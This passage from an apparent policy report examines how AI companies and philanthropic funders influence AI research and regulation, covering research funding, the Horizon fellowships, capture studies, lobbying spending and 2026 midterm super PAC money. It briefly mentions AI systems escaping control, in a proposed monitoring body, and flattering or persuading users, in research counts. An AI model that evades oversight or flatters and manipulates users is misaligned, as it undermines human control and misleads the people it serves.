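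The figures differ partly because a Google engineer who writes a paper on salary has no grant to acknowledge. Measured by acknowledged funding, companies look less dominant than critics often suggest. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public bodies and nonprofits had funded 51 percent of the papers, five times the companies' share, which fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. But authors don't always acknowledge gifts, credits or access to a model, so the companies' true share is probably higher.

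In the same study, 12 percent of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funders and 2 percent of papers with no funder. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI preprints written entirely by company staff roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and grew by another 20 percent in 2025, although university output grew even more over the whole period.

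These studies all show that company ties are common, but none compares the conclusions of researchers with and without such ties. Most of the papers the studies counted are technical work that draws no policy conclusion those ties could bias.

### Does the money change the research?

There is some evidence that companies affect which subjects researchers study. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to problems that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation.

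Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with these problems. The companies published about six papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and neither they nor the universities published any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. The companies' papers had about 120,000 citations, compared with about 79,000 for the universities' papers, even though the universities published more than twice as many.

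Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a school of thought that puts catastrophic risks first. But only 6 percent of university papers addressed the same problems, not much more than the companies' share, so company priorities can't be the whole explanation. A lack of data is probably another reason, since outsiders can't see how people use the products. A keyword search will also miss some relevant papers, and nobody outside the companies can count their unpublished studies.

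Funders may also favor technical work because it costs less. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper based on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. The paper cites two grant programs that mainly supported technical alignment work, one from OpenAI and one from the British government's AI Security Institute, so public funders can have this preference too.

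The most careful study of hidden ties, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), comes from a neighbouring field. It examined 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals, and checked whether any author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. In 49 percent of the articles, at least one author had a tie recent enough for the journal's rules to cover, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent of them. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

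About four-fifths of the authors had no company ties, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company support. Those with ties often judged other researchers' work too. A third of the academic editors had company ties, and the journals disclosed none of them. After allowing for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the articles had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate depends on anonymous reviewers resembling the few who agreed to be named. It also counts having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee as a tie, which many researchers would consider harmless.

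The study also found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. A company that hoped to direct blame towards its users would want this pattern. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say whether funding changed what researchers studied or whether companies chose people who were already studying those subjects.

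Medicine and nutrition have stronger evidence, because researchers have compared the conclusions of studies with different funders. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. A similar comparison would be hard in AI policy, because it needs many studies of the same question, with different funders and answers that a reader can score as good or bad for the company. Researchers have done hundreds of studies on whether a drink is bad for people, but very few on whether a particular licensing rule would work.

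Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* made a similar comparison for academics who had left universities, and reports that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential. However, the companies had mostly hired young scholars with highly cited papers, and some of them may have been at the end of a lucky streak. The comparison also did not measure whether researchers became more favorable to their employers.

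### How outside money pays for government staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a state or local government, a university or an eligible nonprofit, but not from a company. The agency and the lending organisation sign an agreement that sets out the job and who will pay for it. The borrowed person can stay on the organisation's payroll, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. An assignment can last two years and may be extended for two more.

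The act creates an exception to the federal law that normally bars executive-branch officials from accepting an outside salary for their government work. The main conflict-of-interest law still applies to borrowed staff. It keeps them out of matters that affect their own finances or their home organisation's, but it doesn't cover the finances of the organisation's donors. A professor on loan from a university could therefore work on a rule that would enrich the university's largest donor, as long as neither the professor nor the university stood to gain.

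The act's text names executive agencies, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress. It does not name the offices of individual members of Congress, although news reports often say that the act covers fellows in Congress. Those offices take on fellows under House and Senate rules. The Senate requires staff who are paid from outside and work full-time for more than 90 days to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. Such fellowships are routine, and the US Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programs from the Geological Society of America, a veterans' group, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and many others. Horizon has attracted most of the controversy over AI.

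### The dispute over Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Horizon grew out of a program run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the grantmaker's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival.

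In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for fellowships in AI and biosecurity policy. Applicants submitted essays and a CV, and outside advisers helped evaluate the candidates. Those selected received training and then had to persuade an office to take them. Open Philanthropy listed the first 15 fellows in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows, a former Nvidia employee, worked for Senator Martin Heinrich. Horizon took over the program for later groups.

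In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, as summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Heinrich and the two other senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one of the fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

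The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain companies now. They also thought licensing would protect the leading labs from competitors. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, said such rules would give today's leaders an advantage. Either could be right, depending on how a rule is written. A licence required only above a very high level of computing power would exempt most start-ups, while one with a vague threshold might not.

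Companies paid for some congressional fellows more directly. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of six AAAS fellows who would work on AI in the Senate. With five companies contributing, none could threaten the program much by leaving. But combining their money did little to balance their interests, because all five had a financial stake in the same legislation.

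Critics later focused mainly on the ties to Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI companies were influencing the Biden administration from the inside, and he named Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to reconstruct one case. Jason Matheny, the founder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined the White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the personnel act. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration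 to keep export controls.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. According to the records, the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month, which weakens the idea that a donor was paying him for his White House work. Anthropic had no product on the market when the government issued the main chip controls in October 2022, and national security hawks with no stake in the company supported the controls. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced Buchanan's decisions and that the controls harmed the public. The newspaper itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

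In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from them personally, but if the charity has kept the shares, how much it can give away depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined whether Horizon had influenced legislation. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

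### How good are Horizon's answers?

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs and gives donors no part in selecting fellows. It also recruits openly. A notice on a Rutgers University careers page invited anyone eligible to apply by August 30, 2026 for places starting in 2027. This is fairer than filling jobs through friends, though competitive selection may not find the best people. The claim about donors can't apply to the 2021 program, because the donor ran the selection itself. Even an independent selection committee may prefer people who share a funder's concerns, particularly if interest in those concerns is a criterion. Open Philanthropy's call asked for people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology.

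The fellows seem to hold a range of views. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism or of export controls, and several have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. One AI fellow among the first 15 had researched algorithmic fairness and went to work on fairness in government technology, the sort of present-day problem that critics accused the program of crowding out.

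Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones when the newspaper counted. This split is good evidence against party bias but little evidence either way about donor influence, because a donor who wanted to shape AI policy would also want allies in both parties.

Regulators are short of expertise. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes how they can't compete with private salaries and have to rely on companies for information about the companies' own products. Horizon's founder set it up to narrow this gap, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023). As evidence of demand, supporters can also point to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, which noted that 100 congressional offices had wanted one of AAAS's 30 fellows in 2019, and that fellows of TechCongress, a similar program, had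 received seven offers each in 2020.

The shortage is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, since any busy office would like a free employee. A better test is whether offices will pay for fellows when the outside money stops. Many fellows do receive job offers from their hosts or elsewhere in government, which suggests that the offices valued their work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. A donor's 12-month grant can therefore affect who works in government for many years.

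### Dependence on a few donors

Horizon's finances depend heavily on one couple. Open Philanthropy gave it 2.9 million dollars to start, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave it 11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list compiled from public filings, shows only three other grants that year, totaling 140,000 dollars, so Good Ventures supplied about 99 percent of the money listed for 2023. The list would miss gifts from individuals, and it doesn't show whose money funded a 6.5 million dollar grant in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy donors.

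The wider field has more funders, but not many. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for newcomers, names four sources of grants: Coefficient Giving, two other private funders and the British government's AI Security Institute. When so few organisations pay for most of a field, a researcher who offends one has little chance of finding another. Researchers may also come to agree with their funders without noticing.

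Foundations nonetheless offer independence from the companies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an organisation to watch for signs that AI systems are escaping control, funded mostly by philanthropy so that the labs it watches can't cut off its funding. But it acknowledges that philanthropists answer to no voters, that most of those who support AI safety are American, and that they can withdraw their money faster than an election can change a government. It recommends adding public money from several countries.

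### Disclosure, public money and access

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for research on language processing did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and suggest adding a box to the submission form. The box would help only if researchers filled it in honestly and understood what counted as a conflict. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found several researchers who acknowledged company funding and declared no competing interests in the same paper. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticised a prominent article on AI policy because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their roles at companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta.

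Peer reviewers can do more with a disclosure of conflicts of interest than readers can. Before RAND, an American research organisation, published *AI Security Priorities* (2026), it gave the peer reviewers a full list of the authors' conflicts and asked whether the interview design or the scoring could have favoured those interests. Congressional offices could adopt part of this practice by publishing who pays each fellow and which bills the fellow works on.

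Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure reveals a conflict of interest without removing it, and would prefer to cut most financial ties between companies and academics. This would remove the conflict, but universities would lose equipment and data they can't get any other way. A milder rule is to accept company money only if the company can't decide how it is spent. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that companies and foundations support, follows this rule, according to a statement in *Regulating Reality* (2025). The rule prevents a company from ordering a particular study, but the company can still stop giving if it dislikes the results.

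Pooling money from many donors weakens that threat. If ten foundations each supply a tenth of a fund, a researcher who angers one of them puts only a tenth of the budget at risk. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has promised 500 million dollars over five years, and Current AI launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit with 400 million. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) criticizes such funds for paying to raise awareness of AI's problems without requiring independent tests of whether the systems they support work. Pooling also leaves the choice of grants to a small staff, who may share the donors' outlook.

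Governments could pay instead. Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995, which is partly why free fellows are in demand. Public money brings political pressure. For example, the White House told staff at the US government's AI testing center to stop publishing their evaluations. A regulator can also fund its critics directly. Von Knebel gives the example of Canada's energy regulator, which pays nonprofits and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings.

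Public computing power would reduce academics' need for company credits. An *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities recommended subsidised access to frontier models and cited the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot that began in 2024. But the pilot relied on companies. Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Canada built a public system years earlier, but Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that it could meet only about a fifth of researchers' demand for AI chips.

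Researchers can't study conversations that only a company can see, however many chips they have. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of companies' records with personal details protected, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand anything they need. Under their proposal, the law would also shield companies from some liability for what they share, and shield researchers who look for faults in good faith.

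The European Union has a version of this for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for data from the largest online platforms, and a national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds their work. The act gives no general right to study frontier models. Extending the scheme to those models would stop labs from choosing who studies them, but someone would still have to pay the researchers.

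## Studies of how companies influence AI rules

Grants and fellowships influence officials through their advisers. Companies also hire lobbyists, publish their own safety rules, try to win over journalists and fund election campaigns. Researchers have tried to list these methods by interviewing policy experts and categorizing news articles. Official disclosures show part of what companies spend on these efforts.

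### Interviews with 17 policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with think-tank experts in the EU and Britain. The team found interviewees through lists of AI experts, web searches and referrals, and looked for people with varied backgrounds and political views. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This made it easier for interviewees to speak freely about the companies, but left out the people who know most about what company lobbyists ask for.

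Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels for influencing policy and said which mattered most for AI. A prepared list helps people remember channels, but it can also suggest answers. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews. For example, company representatives tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating AI if it wants to beat China. Voluntary promises can have a similar effect. Anthropic gave officials a ready-made model for a law when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and some interviewees worried that such announcements were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have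 the advantage, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, meaning direct persuasion in settings such as private meetings, panels and dinners. One expert said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Trade associations can also make a few large members' position look like the whole industry's view.

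Academic capture came up in ten interviews. A company can look for academics who already agree with it, then endow their posts or invite them onto advisory boards, so that officials hear from them more often. The company can therefore benefit without changing any professor's mind.

Information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones, came up in nine interviews. For instance, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, so officials who wanted to know how the company had built it had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell them.

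Social or intellectual status came up in seven interviews, and one interviewee thought politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Media capture also came up in seven. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets, although two interviewees pointed out that some outlets are very hostile to the industry. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, two years before the AI industry spent heavily on the midterm elections.

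Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that Stigler emphasised. One thought the idea made little sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps most rivals out.

Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

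Wei and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials can check what companies tell them;
- independent funding for academics, think tanks and auditors;
- more disclosure of lobbying, and stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry;
- earlier access for civil society, ideally before anyone has drafted a law;
- procedural checks, such as independent review of new rules and officials whose job is to represent the public.

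Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought that targeted measures could do little about the influence of status and personal networks. Wei and colleagues call their proposals preliminary and warn that consulting more people could slow policy down.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, relied on press coverage instead. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. From those discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, they built a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

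- **Direct influence on policy** (four mechanisms), such as lobbying and political contributions.
- **Conflicting involvement** (three), such as the revolving door, or officials who own part of a company they regulate.
- **Market influence** (four), such as organising smaller firms to oppose a rule.
- **Elusion of law** (six), such as ignoring existing laws or retaliating against whistleblowers.
- **Discourse and epistemic influence** (ten), such as exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms or sponsoring research.

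They tested the list on 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the experts had collected. For the main analysis, they searched Google News for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between October 2023 and March 2025. The period around the British summit also included the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters articles because an analysis of thousands of news sites had rated Reuters the most reliable. They then sampled 75 of the 181 articles whose titles seemed relevant.

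Two members of the team read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and copied out the supporting passages. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one article described the French company Mistral partnering with a German defence start-up to get closer to the German government. One reader had marked this as economic coercion of a government, but the team removed the label because they decided that coercion required an explicit threat.

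Discussion probably caught many mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that a different team could end up with quite different totals.

The final count was 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The two most common categories were "discourse and epistemic influence" and "elusion of law". The readers marked companies as disregarding existing laws in 17 articles and as misinterpreting them in 14. These cases involved antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

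Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments against regulation made by people in the articles, and found at least one in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest came next, then competitiveness, at 12 percent. The researchers treat these arguments as ways of justifying capture, but some may be correct. A badly written rule can slow useful research, and a company that complains about it isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone.

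The researchers state that their work "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and can't show whether the mechanisms affected any regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency is therefore much stronger than their evidence. Several of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. A company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule rather than persuading a government to weaken it, and a company that exaggerates its product's abilities may be trying to impress investors.

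### Opinions and press coverage

| | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 17 interviews | 100 news articles |
| Selection | Expert lists, web searches and referrals; nobody then working for an AI developer | 25 articles from the researchers' own collection; 75 from a filtered search of Reuters coverage |
| What a count means | An expert considered the channel important | Two readers agreed that an article described the mechanism |
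| Most common finding | Agenda-setting | Influence over public debate and knowledge, and elusion of law |
| Comparison with policy made without the influence | None | None |

The results depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. The first group came from people already studying capture, so it isn't surprising that it contained more examples. The Reuters figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare, because most lobbying happens in private and a daily news report may have no reason to mention it.

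Both studies found that companies put a lot of effort into influencing how people think and talk about AI. The researchers used different kinds of evidence, which makes this shared finding somewhat more credible. But the studies aren't fully independent, because Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei and colleagues' work when they reviewed earlier research.

### What companies spend on lobbying

American companies have to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government, which subjects they raise and which parts of the government they contact, but not what they ask for.

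Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's six-month total of roughly $3.5 million was less than a standout AI researcher could earn in a year.

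Spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO seems to count more spending than The Next Web. Its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, compared with The Next Web's $4.4 million, so adding the two sets together would be misleading.

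The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter and, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), $5.9 million in the third. Fortune (2026) reported that eleven leading technology companies spent a total of $20 million in the first three months of the year. Much of this may have been unrelated to AI, since Meta also lobbies on social media. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that in 2025 Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work specifically.

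These reports list broad subjects. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying focused on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met officials at the Commerce Department, which blocked two of the company's models that June and then restored them. The disclosure can't show whether the lobbying affected either decision.

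The figures for Europe are older and also measure access rather than influence. An expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The figure came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In October 2025 it and a German group, LobbyControl, estimated that the digital industry was spending 151 million euros a year on lobbying the EU, about a third more than in 2023.

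### AI money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic.

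In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network, explaining that the group opposed federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). But a gift for other purposes can free up money for campaigning. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and in April Anthropic was the only known donor (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

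The networks spent more on one Democratic congressional primary in New York City than on any other contest. One of the candidates, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not have gained a more sympathetic member of Congress.

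Both networks had high success rates in the primaries, but these show little about what their money achieved, because a network can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 25 wins among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, and two others had not yet had their elections. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

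The networks did worse in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and he linked their caution to growing public anger about AI and data centers. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, more than they spent on any other competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races.

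Election results may still understate the networks' influence. A politician who saw what happened to Bores might drop an AI bill to avoid becoming the next target. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough to make that threat credible in another primary. Votes in the new Congress will be a better measure of this influence than the number of winners, though they won't show which bills politicians were afraid to introduce.

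### Defeats, rivalries and useful requests

The industry has lost some important fights. Congress twice rejected limits on state AI laws in 2025 because members of both parties opposed the limits, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. New York also passed the RAISE Act, although OpenAI reportedly influenced its content. When lawmakers pass a bill that companies oppose and then weaken it to satisfy them, both sides can claim victory.

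Companies also get some of the policies they want. Bloomberg Government reported that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China and that lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from a defence bill. This was a victory for Nvidia rather than for the whole industry, since Anthropic had urged the administration to keep export controls.

The labs also compete over state laws. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were supporting opposing bills in Illinois, according to Fortune (2026). By June, groups favouring stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the midterms, compared with $22 million by groups that wanted fewer restrictions, Fortune (2026) reported. That spending is inconsistent with the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, made to POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

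Rivalry between companies can help officials, because each company has a reason to point out flaws in its rivals' proposals. It helps less when the companies want the same thing. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree about who should be liable for an accident, yet both may prefer that a regulator not set their release dates.

Some company requests probably benefit the public. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful advice mixed with points that suited their employer. Companies also commonly ask the government to make everyone adopt a safety practice that they already follow. The company that asks gains because its competitors have to pay for the practice too, but the public may also be safer.

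*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It adds that many other groups would try to influence a central AI regulator, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. Doctors, for example, might ask for a ban on AI diagnosis because they are worried about patients, their own incomes, or both. A government that ignored AI companies to avoid being captured by them could still be captured by another group.

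### How someone could prove capture

*Law Proofing the Future* explains that capture is more likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, a few companies control much of the money and computing power, and regulators depend on those companies for information. These are good reasons to look for capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

To show that lobbying changed a bill, a researcher would need to know what the bill's sponsor would have done without it. Suppose a bill requires outside testing of AI models, and the requirement disappears a week after a company's lobbyists meet the sponsor. The lobbyists may have persuaded the sponsor to protect the company's profits, or the sponsor may have discovered that nobody was qualified to do the tests, or needed the vote of a colleague who objected to the cost.

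Comparing lobbying budgets with results won't show how much companies influence AI rules. Companies have more reason to lobby when they expect to lose something, so heavy spending can accompany defeats. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, which could explain much of this year's increase in lobbying even if lobbyists have had little effect.

In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in which it argued that its general-purpose AI systems should not be treated as high-risk by default. Time magazine obtained the paper in 2023. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. This is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's paper changed the law, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes and some officials may have agreed with the companies already. The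 final law still regulated developers of general-purpose models by placing separate duties on them.

A stronger test would compare similar decisions with and without the influence. The study of former Senate staff who became lobbyists could do this because their contacts lost power while their expertise stayed the same. Researchers could try something similar with AI bills in American states by comparing drafts from before and after a company opened a lobbying office there, with states where it had no office as a control. They would have to account for companies choosing to lobby in the states that threaten them most. They could also ask legislators to record their plans before meeting lobbyists, though the ones who agreed might be the hardest to influence.

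Even a perfect study of this kind would establish only that the company changed the rule, and not that the change harmed the public.

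## What happened when anyone could comment on or help draft the rules

Lobbyists make most of their requests in private, but anyone can read most public comments and compare them with what the government did next. A White House request for comments on AI policy left such a record. The drafting of an EU code for general-purpose AI and the work of the European committees that write AI standards left less complete records.

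### What a US agency owes a commenter

A federal agency must consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule and explain the final rule's basis and purpose. Courts also require it to respond to significant comments, and they can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. The agency doesn't have to answer every comment or treat comments as votes. If the final rule differs so much from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it, the agency has to invite comments again, which gives officials a reason to avoid large changes.

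Many AI decisions fall outside this procedure. Export controls, such as the order that blocked two of Anthropic's models, are largely exempt. An agency can also issue a request for information to gather ideas before anyone has proposed a rule, but it generally has no legal duty to answer what people send.

Researchers disagree about who benefits from commenting. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence over federal rules, but later studies with more data found that they did. Former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Love found that the comments agencies cite and then reject come particularly from well-resourced groups.

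Tran and colleagues checked whether companies overwhelm AI regulators with technical evidence. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI, and analysed the 2,664 that were long enough and otherwise suitable. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. This is evidence against that theory of regulatory capture, though companies can also present research in meetings. The study did not measure which evidence officials used.

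Most individuals also wrote little. The researchers excluded 10,452 comments for being too short, and individuals wrote about four-fifths of those.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public to say by March 15 what its AI Action Plan should contain. It had already decided that the plan's purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering companies, according to NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the comments. In April the White House (2025) published the 10,068 comments that remained after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, and said the volume of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in AI.

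About 93 percent of the comments came from individuals, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. Around 95 percent of the individual comments were about AI and copyright, and many focused on artists. More than 90 percent were negative, extremely short and, in IFP's judgement, without substance. IFP then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations that seemed most likely to contain policy ideas.

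The organisations asked for very different things. Frontier developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and tended to avoid civil rights and evidence of risks. Think tanks wrote more about security and export controls, while advocacy groups wrote more about ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property.

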